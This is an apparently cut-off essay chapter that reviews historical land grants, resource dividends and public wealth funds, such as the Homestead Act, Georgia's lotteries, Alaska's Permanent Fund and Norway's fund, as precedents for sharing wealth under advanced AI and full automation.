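Governments have handed out land for centuries, far longer than any other productive resource, and historians can often trace what became of it. Land is also easier for inspectors to track than robots would be, because it stays where surveyors marked it. In each case, it matters who received the land, whether they could work it without other capital, who held it a generation later, and whether owning it brought political influence.

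### The Homestead Act

The US Homestead Act of 1862 offered 160 acres of federal land to citizens and to immigrants who intended to become citizens. Applicants had to head a household or be at least 21, and they could not have fought against the United States. They paid about $18 in fees, then had to live on the land for five years, build a house and grow crops. Settlers could instead buy the land after six months for $1.25 an acre.

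People filed around four million claims under the Homestead Act over more than a century. About 1.6 million of these led to final title, covering 270 million acres, a tenth of the country. Trina Williams Shanks, who studies the Act as a way of building wealth, estimates that 46 million American adults alive in 2000 had an ancestor who obtained a homestead. Her estimate doesn't measure how much wealth those families passed down.

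Land could be a small part of the cost of starting a homestead. The government's price for 160 acres was $200, while animals, a plough, seed, fencing, a house and food until the first harvest could cost up to $1,000. A labourer earning a dollar a day would have needed up to 1,000 days' pay for these, so the Homestead Act did little for people without savings.

Bleakley and Ferrie (2012) suggest in *Up from Poverty?* that "free" was more a slogan than a description of the land's price. They cite the historian Paul Gates, who argued that bigger investors often outbid small settlers or bought them out. They also cite Jeremy Atack, who found that the proportion of Midwestern farm workers who owned no land was about the same in 1880 as in 1860.

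Black Americans became citizens only after the Civil War. Most then lived in the South and could not afford to move west, and only about 3,500 obtained homesteads on the Great Plains. Chinese immigrants could not apply because the law barred them from becoming citizens. Single women and widows could claim land, but most married women could not. Native American nations lost most of the land the government gave away.

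Homesteaders also received much less land than other claimants. According to the US National Archives, the government disposed of about 500 million acres between 1862 and 1904, and only 80 million went to homesteaders. Most of the rest went to speculators, ranchers, miners, loggers and railroads. Congress gave the railroads about 130 million acres between 1850 and 1871, and they sold much of it to settlers. Some companies paid people to file false homestead claims. Historians used to think this was very common, but Edwards, Friefeld and Wingo examined claims in Nebraska for *Homesteading the Plains* (2017) and judged fewer than a tenth fraudulent.

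The Act allowed homesteaders to sell or mortgage their land once they had title. In Kansas, where many people had homesteaded, tenants ran 16% of farms in 1880 and 35% in 1900. This rise shows that giving out land in small plots did not keep ownership as widespread as it had been at the start. It does not mean that a fifth of owners lost their farms, because some of the tenants were young farmers saving to buy.

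Homesteading may also have slowed economic development in some places. Mattheis and Raz, in *There's No Such Thing as Free Land*, find that areas with more homesteading are poorer and more rural today than similar areas with less. The Homestead Act drew people into farming and required them to stay for five years, and the places they settled were slower to develop other industries.

Owning a farm gave settlers some political influence, but less economic independence than they had hoped for. They still needed bank loans and a railroad to carry their wheat, and often only one railroad was within reach. Plains farmers organised against high freight rates and helped found the Populist Party, which won four western states in the 1892 presidential election. They had to use their votes to fight the railroads because owning land gave them no control over the tracks. Maria would similarly depend on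 whoever owned the robots that could farm her 70 acres.

### Georgia's land lotteries

The history of the Homestead Act cannot show how much the land itself helped, because people who chose to homestead differed from those who stayed at home. Georgia unintentionally avoided this problem when it began giving out land by lottery after a series of corruption scandals in the 1790s. The state eventually distributed almost three-quarters of its territory this way.

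Bleakley and Ferrie study Georgia's 1832 lottery, which gave away land the state had taken from the Cherokee Nation. The US army later forced the Cherokees west in the march known as the Trail of Tears. Nearly every adult white man in the state took part in the lottery. Black people, enslaved or free, and Native Americans could not enter.

A winner received a parcel worth about $700 on average, close to the median wealth of the time. He did not have to farm or even visit it, and could sell his claim immediately. Since chance alone decided who won, any later difference between large groups of winners and losers should come from the prize.

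To find that difference, Bleakley and Ferrie checked a sample of more than 14,000 eligible men against the state's published list of winners. They then found the men's wealth in the 1850 census, 18 years after the draw. The census recorded two kinds of wealth, real estate and enslaved people, so part of a winner's gain may have been ownership of enslaved people.

Winners were on average $700 richer than losers in 1850. That was about $20,000 in 2010 money measured by consumer prices, or $142,000 by unskilled wages. But the poorest third of winners were as poor as the poorest third of losers. Nearly all the gain appeared in the upper half of the distribution, so wealth was more unequal among winners than among losers.

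A simplified example shows how both results can be true:

| | Losers' wealth in 1850 | Winners' wealth in 1850 |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest third | $0 | $0 |
| Middle third | $700 | $1,200 |
| Richest third | $3,000 | $4,600 |
| Average | $1,233 | $1,933 |

The simplest reading of the figures is that men who would have been poor without the prize did not keep the money. But the figures compare groups rather than follow individuals, so some men who would have been poor may have used the prize to become rich, while others who would have been comfortable lost everything.

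The prize was big enough to turn a landless labourer into an ordinary farmer, yet 18 years later it had no visible effect at the bottom of the wealth distribution. This is a problem for one popular argument for giving people assets, which is that poor people stay poor because they cannot afford the minimum needed to start a farm or business. If that were so, a large grant should have helped them most. Bleakley and Ferrie suggest that some winners wanted to spend early, lacked the skill to run a farm or took reckless risks, but they cannot tell which of these mattered most. They rule out failure to claim the land as an explanation, because men who ended up poor had claimed theirs about as often as other winners.

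Smaller grants have sometimes done better. In an experiment in Sri Lanka, small business owners received grants worth about a month's unskilled wages, and their profits rose substantially. They already had a use for the money, whereas a winner of Georgia's land lottery might have received 160 acres of forest a week's journey away.

The prize did little for winners' children or grandchildren either. *Shocking Behavior* (Bleakley and Ferrie, 2013) found that winners had slightly more children than losers but did not send them to school more. Winners' sons were no wealthier or more literate as adults than losers' sons, and winners' grandchildren did no better at school.

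The original parcel sizes lasted longer than the winners' fortunes. Georgia's surveyors had divided different areas into parcels of different sizes. In a separate paper on these surveys, Bleakley and Ferrie found that farms still closely reflected those sizes 50 to 80 years later, and that the effect took about 150 years to disappear. They estimate that poorly sized farms reduced land values by about a fifth in the late nineteenth century. If land had been easy to trade, farmers should soon have rearranged the parcels into whatever size worked best. But a farmer who wanted to combine four parcels had to find and bargain with every owner, and a single refusal could block the plan.

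These results are evidence against a single large grant that people can sell at once. They are weaker evidence against a yearly payment, because someone who wastes one year's money still receives the next year's. They also come from a society where a man who lost his winnings could go back to earning wages, which might not be possible after full automation.

### Land for freed slaves

In January 1865, near the end of the American Civil War, General William Sherman set aside a strip of coast from South Carolina to Florida for families freed from slavery. Each family could have up to 40 acres. By June, about 40,000 people had settled on 400,000 acres. Many knew the fields well because they had worked them as slaves. The army lent some of the settlers mules.

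Sherman had given the settlers only a right to occupy the land until the government decided on permanent ownership. President Andrew Johnson, who took office in April, pardoned most former Confederates and returned their property. Over the next year or so, soldiers removed most settlers who would not sign contracts to work for the old owners. A generation later, Black families in most of the area were working land that belonged to someone else.

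Some families on the Sea Islands of South Carolina did keep their farms. The government had seized land there for unpaid taxes and sold it, so the buyers held full legal title. One buyer was Robert Smalls, who had escaped slavery during the Civil War and later served five terms in Congress. He bought his former owner's house and defended his title in the Supreme Court in 1878.

Congress tried again with the Southern Homestead Act of 1866, which opened 46 million acres in five southern states. Much of it was swamp, forest or poor soil, and few freed people could afford to clear it. Only about a thousand of them obtained title before Congress repealed the Act ten years later.

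The Cherokee Nation's experience suggests what might have happened if freed people in the American South had received land. Some Cherokees had also owned slaves, and an 1866 treaty required the Nation, by then in what is now Oklahoma, to make freed people citizens. Any citizen could farm unused land without buying it. In *Land and Racial Wealth Inequality* (2011), Melinda Miller found that the wealth gap between Black and other households in 1880 was much smaller in the Cherokee Nation than in the South. The two places differed in other ways, including how safely Black farmers could keep what they earned, so land may not explain the whole difference.

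Land seems to have helped these families more than it helped the poorest winners in Georgia. One likely reason is that white Georgians had other ways to make a living, while freed people without land usually had to work for a planter on the planter's terms. People without wages after full automation would also have few alternatives but, unlike freed people, they would have no labour that an owner wanted.

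### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan and South Korea gave land to the people already farming it. Both governments forced landlords to sell everything above a limit of about three hectares (seven acres) of ordinary rice land, then resold it to tenants on easy terms.

In 1949, Taiwan limited rents to 37.5% of the main crop. It then sold public land, much of it previously Japanese-owned, and in 1953 began to buy out landlords. A tenant paid two and a half times the annual harvest for the land, spread over ten years at 4% interest. The payments came to about 31% of the harvest each year, less than the rent had been, and at the end the family owned the farm. Families also paid the land tax, but they did not need to buy new equipment or learn a new trade.

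In South Korea, the American occupation authorities sold Japanese-owned land in 1948, and the new government extended the reform to Korean landlords in 1950. Buyers owed one and a half times the annual harvest and had five years to pay. The government paid the landlords in bonds, which lost most of their value in the inflation of the Korean War. Tenants worked nearly two-thirds of Korean farmland in 1945 and less than a tenth in 1951.

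In *Land Reform in Taiwan, 1950–1961*, Oliver Kim and Jen-Kuan Wang find that Taiwan's reforms had mixed results, though popular accounts often credit land reform with starting both countries' rapid growth. Rice yields rose where the government sold public land, but buying out landlords had no clear effect on yields. The buyouts may have helped industry instead, because the new farms were so small that some family members left for factory work.

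Taiwan's limit on holdings kept land ownership widespread for a generation, since a successful farmer could not buy up all the land in a village. It also kept farms at around one hectare, which made it harder to use large machines. By the 1980s, most farm families earned more from other work than from farming. The land had supported them while they moved into paid jobs, but it did not have to replace the income from those jobs.

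Landlords lost much of their political power, but small farmers did not gain control of the state. Taiwan remained under martial law until 1987, and South Korea had authoritarian governments for most of the same period. The reforms were possible partly because the governments owed the landlords little. Taiwan's rulers had just arrived from mainland China with their own army and owned almost no land on the island. A government that depended on the owners of AI for tax revenue and weapons would find it much harder to impose similar reforms on them.

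### Paying people for land instead of giving it to them

The political writer Thomas Paine thought it was too late to divide up the land. In *Agrarian Justice* (1797), he argued that the earth had originally belonged to everyone. Farming had made it far more productive, and farmers deserved to keep the value they added. But because nobody could separate the improvements from the land itself, landowners had ended up with both, and everyone else had lost their share of a common inheritance.

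Paine therefore wanted to leave land in private hands and compensate everybody for the loss, rich and poor. He called this "not charity but a right". Each person would receive £15 at 21, roughly half a farm labourer's yearly wage and enough to buy a cow and some tools. Everyone aged 50 or over would receive £10 a year.

Thomas Paine estimated that private property in England was worth £1.3 billion and that about a thirtieth of it, £43.3 million, changed hands each year when its owners died. He proposed taking 10% of the £30 million that went to close family and 20% of the remaining £13.3 million, which would raise about £5.67 million a year.

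| | People | Payment | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 50 or over | 400,000 | £10 a year | £4,000,000 |
| Turning 21 | 90,000 | £15 once | £1,350,000 |
| Blind or disabled people | As many as the money allowed | £10 a year | £316,666 |

Paine proposed taxing all inherited property, although his argument began with common ownership of the earth. He justified the broader tax by arguing that nobody could become rich without society, so the rich owed part of their wealth back to it. This second argument applies to a data centre as much as to a field, while the first covers only the land under the building, the minerals in the chips and the sunlight or fuel that powers them.

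Henry George, an American journalist, proposed a narrower and much heavier tax. In *Progress and Poverty* (1879), he argued that poverty persisted in cities that kept getting richer because landowners captured the gains through higher rents, even if they did nothing. He wanted the government to take nearly all the rent of bare land each year, leave buildings untaxed and abolish other taxes.

Suppose a city plot would rent for $10,000 a year without its building. Let R be that rent, t the fraction the government takes and r the return investors expect. The price of the bare plot is then:

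P = R(1 − t) / r

With r at 5% and no tax, the plot sells for $200,000. If the government takes 80% of the rent, it collects $8,000 a year and the price falls to $40,000. The owner pays the same amount whether the plot holds a tower or a car park, so the tax doesn't discourage building. The owner also can't easily pass the tax on to tenants, because the amount of land and what tenants will pay for it have not changed.

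The fall in price is also the main difficulty. Someone who bought the plot for $200,000 the week before would lose $160,000 and might still have a mortgage to pay. Evidence from Denmark suggests that such losses would happen. Høj, Jørgensen and Schou found that when a 2007 reform changed local land taxes, house prices moved by about the full value of the expected change in future tax. Valuers also have to estimate what land would be worth without its buildings, which is difficult in a city centre where few empty plots sell.

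George wanted to spend the revenue from his land tax mainly on government and shared amenities. Paying it out equally would instead fund a version of Paine's dividend that grew with rents. Citizens would get income from land without having to farm it, find a tenant or resist an early offer to buy. But they would give up control over any particular plot and depend on a legislature to keep paying them, as with any other cash benefit.

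But as long as natural resources account for only about 5% of global income, such a dividend could replace only a small part of most people's wages.

### Keeping land for people

Few current proposals would give people land to replace their wages. Girishankar's "AI Homestead", despite its name, is mainly about skills and compute. The proposals that do concern land mostly aim to keep machines off it.

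In Plan A, the scenario in which permit fees pay for a Citizen's Dividend, the world has three kinds of territory by 2036. Robots work in industrial zones, many people live in new tower complexes close to nature, and everything else, "99% of the world", becomes a historic or nature preserve, according to the scenario text quoted in *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040*. Cities such as Paris and New York look much as they did in 2025.

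The same essay points out that Plan A does not explain how this happens. Nature reserves now cover about 18% of the area that governments count towards their conservation targets, and countries are struggling to reach 30% by 2030. Someone would have to decide whose neighbourhood became an industrial zone and what to do about people who refused to leave. If the market decided, the richest communities would probably be the ones that survived unchanged. One reader replied that early advanced AI would need at most 1% of the Earth's surface and probably far less. If so, setting aside the rest would cost little, but a claim on that land would also earn its holder little rent.

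*Sanctuary for Humans* goes further and suggests reserving the Earth, or even the whole solar system, for humans forever. One reason it gives is that people who fear for their own survival cannot think clearly about what should happen in the rest of the universe, and a guarantee might help them do so.

A reserve of this kind protects people against losing their homes to machines, one of the dangers Korinek and Stiglitz wanted to prevent. It provides no income, and because it gives nobody a personal claim, it would last only as long as whoever enforced the boundary wanted it to.

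### Shares in space

Plan A also includes a land grant in space. In its epilogue and a supplement on space governance, people receive tradable claims on the resources of other stars and galaxies. Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* that the planners moved this material out of the main text because they worried Washington policymakers would find galaxy auctions too strange. The AI Futures Project lists the supplement under "Speculative Analysis".

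*Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, an essay by a reader who otherwise likes the plan, objects to letting people sell their galaxies. Rich people could use their assets on Earth to buy other people's galaxies, so whoever was wealthy when advanced AI arrived would stay ahead forever. The essay argues that this would matter even if everyone were rich by today's standards. People who run their minds on computers could use energy to live longer, so someone with a thousand galaxies might live about a thousand times as long as someone with one.

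A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the planners' announcement, doubts that so many people would sell, because if everyone received about one ten-billionth of the reachable universe, there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. But buyers would only need to pay what owners would accept, rather than what a galaxy was worth in the long run. World household wealth is roughly $500 trillion. If buyers spent a tenth of it and half the world's people sold, each seller would receive about $12,500, which many people would accept for something they could never visit.

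Georgia's lottery is the nearest precedent, since it also gave people saleable claims to distant land that most of them had never seen. By 1850 the poorest third of winners were no better off for having won. This supports the essay's worry, but each parcel was worth about as much as a typical man's total wealth, and nobody knows what a galaxy would sell for.

According to the essay, the planners' supplement suggests a waiting period before people can sell, and mentions releasing 10% of resources now, another 10% in a century and another 10% in a thousand years. The essay proposes banning sales altogether or handing out only the nearest 1,000 light-years at first. Later generations would decide who received each further 1,000-light-year shell. If stars were evenly spread, the shell between 9,000 and 10,000 light-years away would contain 271 times as many as the first sphere, so this rule would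 leave almost everything to be allocated later. A commenter pointed out that if people could copy themselves, someone who made 999 copies before the next round might collect a thousand shares. The essay's author suggests counting all the copies as one person.

Someone would also have to enforce the claims across distances that light takes millions of years to cross. Planners suggest that every probe sent to another star could carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" to stop colonists from seizing what belonged to others. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, develops this idea but acknowledges that a flaw shared by all the nightwatchmen could be disastrous. Forethought considers how to allocate space resources in the first place a "very open" question. *On owning galaxies* argues that property rights may not survive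 superintelligence at all.

A government could not legally hand out titles to land in space, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory there. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would have made the Moon's resources a common heritage, but the major space powers have largely ignored it. Brookings Register's *Capitalism and the cosmos is space a private asset?* (2025) notes that no global body has clear authority over space resources. The United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have gone ahead with national systems for licensing companies to extract these resources.

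On 3 November 2026 President Trump proclaimed space "the province of all humans" and open to permanent settlement by Americans. Marcia Smith (2026) reported in *Trump Issues "American Declaration of Freedom in Space"* that the proclamation provides no money or instructions. Scott Pace, a former White House space official, told her that the phrase does not make space a global commons in law, so it gives ordinary citizens no share of anything.

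A person with title to an asteroid would still need a way to reach it, just as a homesteader needed a plough and a railroad. Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (2026) discusses why SpaceX could soon give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity. Launch companies could decide which claims were worth anything, unless the law required them to carry other people's machines at a reasonable price.

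## What do the Alaska dividend and other public funds show?

Alaska has come closer than any other government to paying the dividend that Thomas Paine proposed. Every year since 1982, the state has paid nearly every resident, including children, from a fund that started with oil money. The payments are small compared with a wage. In the past decade, politicians have not spent the fund's protected capital, but they have often paid residents much less than the formula in state law would give them.

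### How Alaska turned oil into a yearly payment

Alaska's government owns the land under its largest oilfields, so companies that pump the oil pay it a royalty, a share of what they extract. In 1969 the state sold drilling rights at Prudhoe Bay for about $900 million, and the legislature soon spent the money. Before large-scale production began, Governor Jay Hammond argued that income from oil belonged to future Alaskans as well as present ones.

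In 1976, Alaska voters approved a constitutional amendment that requires the state to put at least 25% of its mineral royalties and some related income into the Alaska Permanent Fund, as the Alaska Supreme Court explained in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). The fund's managers can only invest this principal, and spending it would require another constitutional amendment. The fund's income has no such protection. The amendment sends it to the state's general budget "unless otherwise provided by law", and the legislature has chosen to keep it in a separate account called the earnings reserve.

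Only a small part of the oil's value has to go into the fund. If a company pumps $100 worth of oil and pays a royalty of one eighth, the state receives $12.50 and must save $3.13. It can spend the rest, along with the taxes it collects from oil companies.

The fund grew mainly because its managers invested the savings in shares, bonds and property around the world. New oil revenue equalled 12.2% of the fund's value in 1982 but only 0.6% in 2016, according to figures cited in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022). By mid-2026 the fund held $91.9 billion, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026).

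The legislature's first dividend plan, in 1980, would have paid more to people who had lived in Alaska longer. The US Supreme Court struck it down for treating residents unequally. The state paid its first dividends, of $1,000 each, in 1982, and since then everyone who qualifies in a given year has received the same amount. Applicants must have lived in Alaska for at least a year, and people in prison for a felony are among the few residents excluded.

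A formula in state law sets the payment. Let I₁ to I₅ be the fund's net income in each of the last five years and N the number of people who qualify. The dividend is then:

D = 0.5 × 0.21 × (I₁ + I₂ + I₃ + I₄ + I₅) / N

The formula takes 21% of the fund's income over five years, or slightly more than one average year's income, and pays half of that to residents. Because the formula averages five years, one bad year on the stock market doesn't wipe out the payment.

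In 2016 the legislature followed the formula and voted to transfer $1.362 billion for dividends, which implies the fund had earned about $13 billion over five years. The governor then cut the transfer by almost half.

| | Under the formula | After the governor's veto |
|---|---|---|
| Net income over five years | About $13 billion | About $13 billion |
| 21% of that income | About $2.72 billion | About $2.72 billion |
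| Transfer for dividends | $1.362 billion | $696 million |
| Payment per person | About $2,000 | $1,022 |

### Work, poverty and spending

Nearly everyone in Alaska receives the dividend, so economists cannot compare recipients with similar Alaskans who get nothing. Jones and Marinescu instead built a "synthetic Alaska", a weighted average of other states that resembled Alaska in the five years before the dividend began. For employment, the average combines Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota.

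From 1982 to 2014, the share of people with jobs was 0.1 percentage points higher in Alaska than in its synthetic control, a weighted average of other states. Repeating the comparison 1,836 times with other states and starting years produced a larger gap about 94% of the time, so there is no sign that the dividend changed employment.

Part-time work did increase. The share of Alaskans with part-time jobs was 1.8 percentage points higher than in the synthetic state, a rise of 17%, and only 2% of the other comparisons produced a gap that large. The increase among married women was 3.5 points. Some people probably moved from full-time to part-time work, while others who would not otherwise have worked may have taken part-time jobs.

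Jones and Marinescu think two effects may have cancelled out. Studies of lottery winners suggest that the extra income alone should have lowered employment by about 1.7 points. But Alaskans also spend their dividends in local shops and restaurants, which then hire more people, and earlier research suggests this should have raised employment by about 1.0 point. The estimate of the overall effect is too imprecise to confirm this, since its margin of error runs from a fall of 3.0 points to a rise of 3.3.

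The dividend also brings money into Alaska from investments elsewhere. A national dividend paid from taxes on domestic companies would take spending power from some people in the same economy, so it would probably create fewer jobs. The average family in the study received about $3,900 a year, which few people could live on. The results are good evidence that a modest dividend does not make large numbers of people stop working, but they don't show how people would respond to a payment large enough to replace a wage.

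The dividend reduces poverty. Matthew Berman and Random Reamey of the University of Alaska Anchorage estimated in 2016 that it kept 15,000 to 25,000 people, or 2–3% of the population, above the poverty line each year. Berman later estimated that it lowered the poverty rate among rural Alaska Natives from 28% to 22%. These estimates come from subtracting the dividend from people's incomes and counting how many more would be poor, which leaves out any extra work people might have done without it.

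Economists have disagreed about how quickly people spend the dividend. Chang-Tai Hsieh found in 2003 that households did not noticeably increase their spending when it arrived, as theory predicts for a payment people expect. Lorenz Kueng later used bank and credit card records and found that people spent about 25 cents of each dollar on everyday goods and services within three months. Richer households spent a larger share than poorer ones.

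Paying everyone at once has had some side effects. Brett Watson, Mouhcine Guettabi and Matthew Reimer found that police in Anchorage, the state's largest city, handled 14% more incidents involving drugs or alcohol the day after payment. Over the following four weeks, property crime was 8% lower than usual.

### Why the fund is safer than the dividend

Hammond hoped a yearly dividend would give voters a reason to defend the fund. For a long time it seemed to work. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could use some of the fund's earnings to pay for government, and 83% said no.

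The price of oil fell by more than half between 2014 and 2016. Alaska has no state income tax or general sales tax and had relied on oil for most of its budget, so it soon ran a deficit of more than $3 billion. Governor Bill Walker vetoed part of the money for the 2016 dividend to help close the gap. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a three-quarters vote, but it did not hold one.

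State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment let the legislature dedicate the fund's income to dividends by law, so dividends should be paid automatically and no governor could veto them. The Alaska Supreme Court disagreed. Alaska's constitution forbids the state to dedicate revenue to a particular purpose, because its framers wanted elected officials to choose priorities each year. The court found that the amendment made an exception for money going into the fund but not for money coming out. The dividend therefore needed a yearly vote and was subject to the governor's veto, like other state spending.

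The legislature had voted on the transfer every year since 1982. Residents had come to think of the dividend as something they owned, but legally it had always depended on that vote.

The ruling left the fund's principal much better protected than the dividend. Spending the principal would require a constitutional amendment, which two thirds of each chamber of the legislature must propose and a majority of voters must approve. A simple majority of legislators can shrink the dividend, and the governor can do so alone unless three quarters of legislators vote to override the cut.

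In 2018 the legislature limited annual withdrawals from the fund to 5.25% of its average value over five earlier years, falling to 5% from mid-2021. At 5%, an average value of $76 billion would allow a withdrawal of $3.8 billion. The money now pays for both dividends and public services, but the law does not specify how to divide it. Lawmakers also left the old dividend formula in law but have mostly ignored it.

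| Year | Payment | What determined it |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 | The formula |
| 2016 | $1,022 | The governor's veto |
| 2020 | $992 | The legislature's budget |
| 2022 | $3,284, including $662 for energy costs | The budget, after oil prices had risen |
| 2024 | $1,702, including $298 for energy costs | The budget, which gave dividends about a quarter of the withdrawal |
| 2025 | $1,000 | A fixed amount in the budget |
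| 2026 | $1,200, including $200 for energy costs | A fixed amount in the budget |

Until 2025, the legislature normally set a total for dividends and the state divided it among recipients. That year, lawmakers instead wrote a payment of $1,000 per recipient into the budget, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, which would be worth more than $3,000 today.

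Governor Mike Dunleavy won office in 2018 after promising to pay the full amount set by the formula, but he could not deliver larger dividends. For the 2026 budget year he proposed $2.58 billion for dividends, up from $996.3 million the year before, according to NASBO, an association of state budget officials. Legislators chose the $1,000 payment instead.

Alaska's legislators had strong reasons not to pay a larger dividend. The Alaska Permanent Fund sent the state $3.8 billion in the year to June 2026, about two thirds of the revenue that legislators could spend freely, Alaska News reported. Dividing all of it among 600,000 recipients would have given each about $6,300, but schools, police and other services would have lost most of their funding. The following year's budget included a $1,200 dividend, an extra $144 million for education and an estimated surplus of $40 million, according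 to Sabbatini in the Juneau Independent. Distributing that surplus would have added only about $67 to each dividend.

Cutting the dividend to balance a budget is nevertheless hardest on poorer people. A $1,000 cut takes 5% of the income of a person who earns $20,000, but only 0.5% for a person who earns $200,000. Keithley (2026), in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response*, adds that richer families have other investments to fall back on. In 2024 the top fifth of American households averaged about $10,200 in income from property, against $1,300 for the middle fifth. An income tax would spread the cost more fairly, but legislators would have to vote for a new tax, whereas they can reduce the dividend just by approving a smaller payment.

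The principal is also not fully protected. The legislature can transfer some earnings into it each year to offset inflation, but is not required to. Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026) reports that the legislature made no such transfer for the second year in a row. Earnings that are not transferred stay in the reserve, where a simple majority of legislators can spend them.

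Alaskans also own no part of the fund personally, unlike shareholders in Alaska Native corporations. They cannot sell or inherit a stake, and they lose the dividend if they move away. This has kept claims equal for decades, because nobody can buy up other people's. But it also means residents have only their votes in elections to influence how much the legislature pays.

A country could make its dividend harder to cut by putting the formula in its constitution, but public services would then take all the losses when money ran short. Guaranteeing the dividend a fixed percentage of withdrawals from the fund would share the losses. If the law guaranteed half, Alaska's $3.8 billion withdrawal would pay each recipient about $3,200, and a fall in withdrawals would reduce dividends and services equally.

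### Norway pays for services instead

Norway saves far more of its oil income than Alaska does and pays no individual dividends. It taxes oil companies' profits at 78%, owns part of many oilfields and holds two thirds of the oil company Equinor. The net income from these sources goes into the Government Pension Fund Global, which invests only abroad. The fund is worth around $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian. Alaska's fund is worth about $124,000 per resident.

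Since 2001 Norwegian governments have followed a rule to spend, over time, no more than the fund's expected return after inflation. They put that return at 4% and lowered it to 3% in 2017. Three percent of the fund's $2 trillion is $60 billion a year, or nearly $11,000 per person. Withdrawals help pay for hospitals, schools and pensions, and cover between a fifth and a quarter of the government's budget.

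The constitution does not protect Norway's fund, so a parliamentary majority could spend it. The fund has lasted partly because the main parties agree on the rule and because Norwegians still pay high taxes, so the state has never depended on the fund as heavily as Alaska now does. Investing abroad also protects the fund by keeping politicians from using it to support favoured companies at home. It also mattered that Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, because oil money has helped autocrats elsewhere.

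Norway's approach avoids a yearly fight over the size of a cheque, but it makes each person's benefit harder to see. An Alaskan notices immediately when the payment falls from $2,000 to $1,000, but a Norwegian whose hospital becomes a little slower may never connect it with the fund. Under full automation, services alone would also leave most people without money to buy what the state does not provide.

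### Mongolia promised money it did not have

In Mongolia's 2008 election, the two main parties competed to offer citizens a share of the country's mining boom. One promised each citizen 1 million tugriks and the other promised 1.5 million (about $1,300). The following year parliament set up the Human Development Fund to pay citizens from mining taxes, royalties and dividends.

From 2010 to 2012 the fund made cash payments that reached 21,000 tugriks a month, about $17. Mining revenue could not cover them, so the government borrowed and took advance payment for coal from Chalco, a Chinese state-owned company. Inflation rose above 10%, partly because of heavy government spending. The universal payments ended in 2012, but Mongolia still had to supply the coal that Chalco had already paid for.

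Alaska saved for about six years before paying its first dividend, and it paid from investment returns. Mongolia spent its mining income before much had arrived, so its fund had no capital to keep the payments going when coal prices fell.

The government also gave every citizen shares in Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi, a state company that owns one of the world's largest coal deposits. Each person received 536 shares at first and later 1,072. The government planned to list the company on foreign stock exchanges, where the shares would get a market price, but the listing was repeatedly delayed. Most people could not sell their shares and received no dividend for nearly a decade. Before the 2012 election, the government offered elderly and disabled people cash for their shares.

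Citizens owned the shares as property, which made them harder to cancel than the cash payments. But the state still controlled the company and decided whether it would list on a stock exchange or pay dividends. Citizens who receive shares in an AI company could be in the same position if its founders keep control and prefer to reinvest the profits.

### Funds that would own AI companies

Altman proposed a fund of this kind three years before he suggested sharing out compute. His 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, described an American Equity Fund. Companies above a certain size would give the fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year, and landowners would pay it 2.5% of the value of their land in cash. Every adult would receive a yearly payment in dollars and company shares.

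Altman assumed that American companies were worth about $50 trillion and privately owned land $30 trillion, and that both would double in ten years. A 2.5% tax on $160 trillion would raise $4 trillion, or $16,000 for each of 250 million adults. Because the tax would lower asset prices, he reduced the estimate to about $13,500.

Handing over 2.5% of a company's shares each year would not use up its cash, but it would leave the original owners with about 78% of the company after ten years (0.975^10) and 53% after 25. How much of the rest citizens owned would depend on how many had sold their shares. Altman wanted to stop people from selling future payments or borrowing against them, though they could do as they liked with what they had already received. He also proposed a constitutional amendment to limit how far governments could change the tax. Alaska's experience suggests that the amendment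 should protect the payment as well.

OpenAI's 2026 proposal for a public wealth fund is less specific. The fund would invest in AI companies and other firms that benefit from AI, and it could pay the returns to citizens. OpenAI left governments and AI companies to work out the initial funding together. Funding is the hardest part of the plan, because a fund that has to buy shares at market price needs an enormous amount of money and gains only the returns above its cost of funding.

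Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed something much larger, a 50% public stake in major AI companies. Its effect would depend on the kind of shares the public held. At Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, the right to profits and the right to vote are almost completely separate. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the seven founders hold a single share with 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company's stock, with no general vote. A trust elects four of the seven directors. The public could therefore be entitled to half of such a company's profits without any say in how it is run, or hold half the votes and receive no income.

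The owners of AI companies have made two recent offers. One is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which Anthropic announced in October 2026 and which would hold 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approved. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. If the baseline were $2 trillion and the value reached $3 trillion, the board could raise the stake to 7%, worth $210 billion.

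Anthropic's fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay "specific populations" directly, and the company gives AI's effects on workers as an example of a problem it could address. But the fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. Citizens have no right to payments from it, and voters have no say in who benefits. ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reported that Anthropic expects about 20% of its shares to go to the public good, including donations pledged by founders and employees.

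Elon Musk responded that Anthropic should give the shares directly to the public. The next day he promised that in 2027 he would give "every kid in America" one of his own shares in SpaceX, which also develops AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *Musk pledges 1 SpaceX share for every child in America*, notes that Musk did not specify an age limit or whether children had to be citizens. Musk called the gift "the first of many" but did not elaborate. At $146.03 a share, giving one to each of the 72 million people under 18 would cost him about $10.5 billion.

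The table below shows what such stakes would be worth if the recipients shared them equally. The last column assumes each person could withdraw 4% a year. Berkowitz says a 5% stake in Anthropic could be worth about $100 billion, which implies a value of $2 trillion for the whole company.

| | Total value | Per person | Income at 4% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska's fund, among 600,000 recipients | $91.9 billion | $153,000 | $6,100 |
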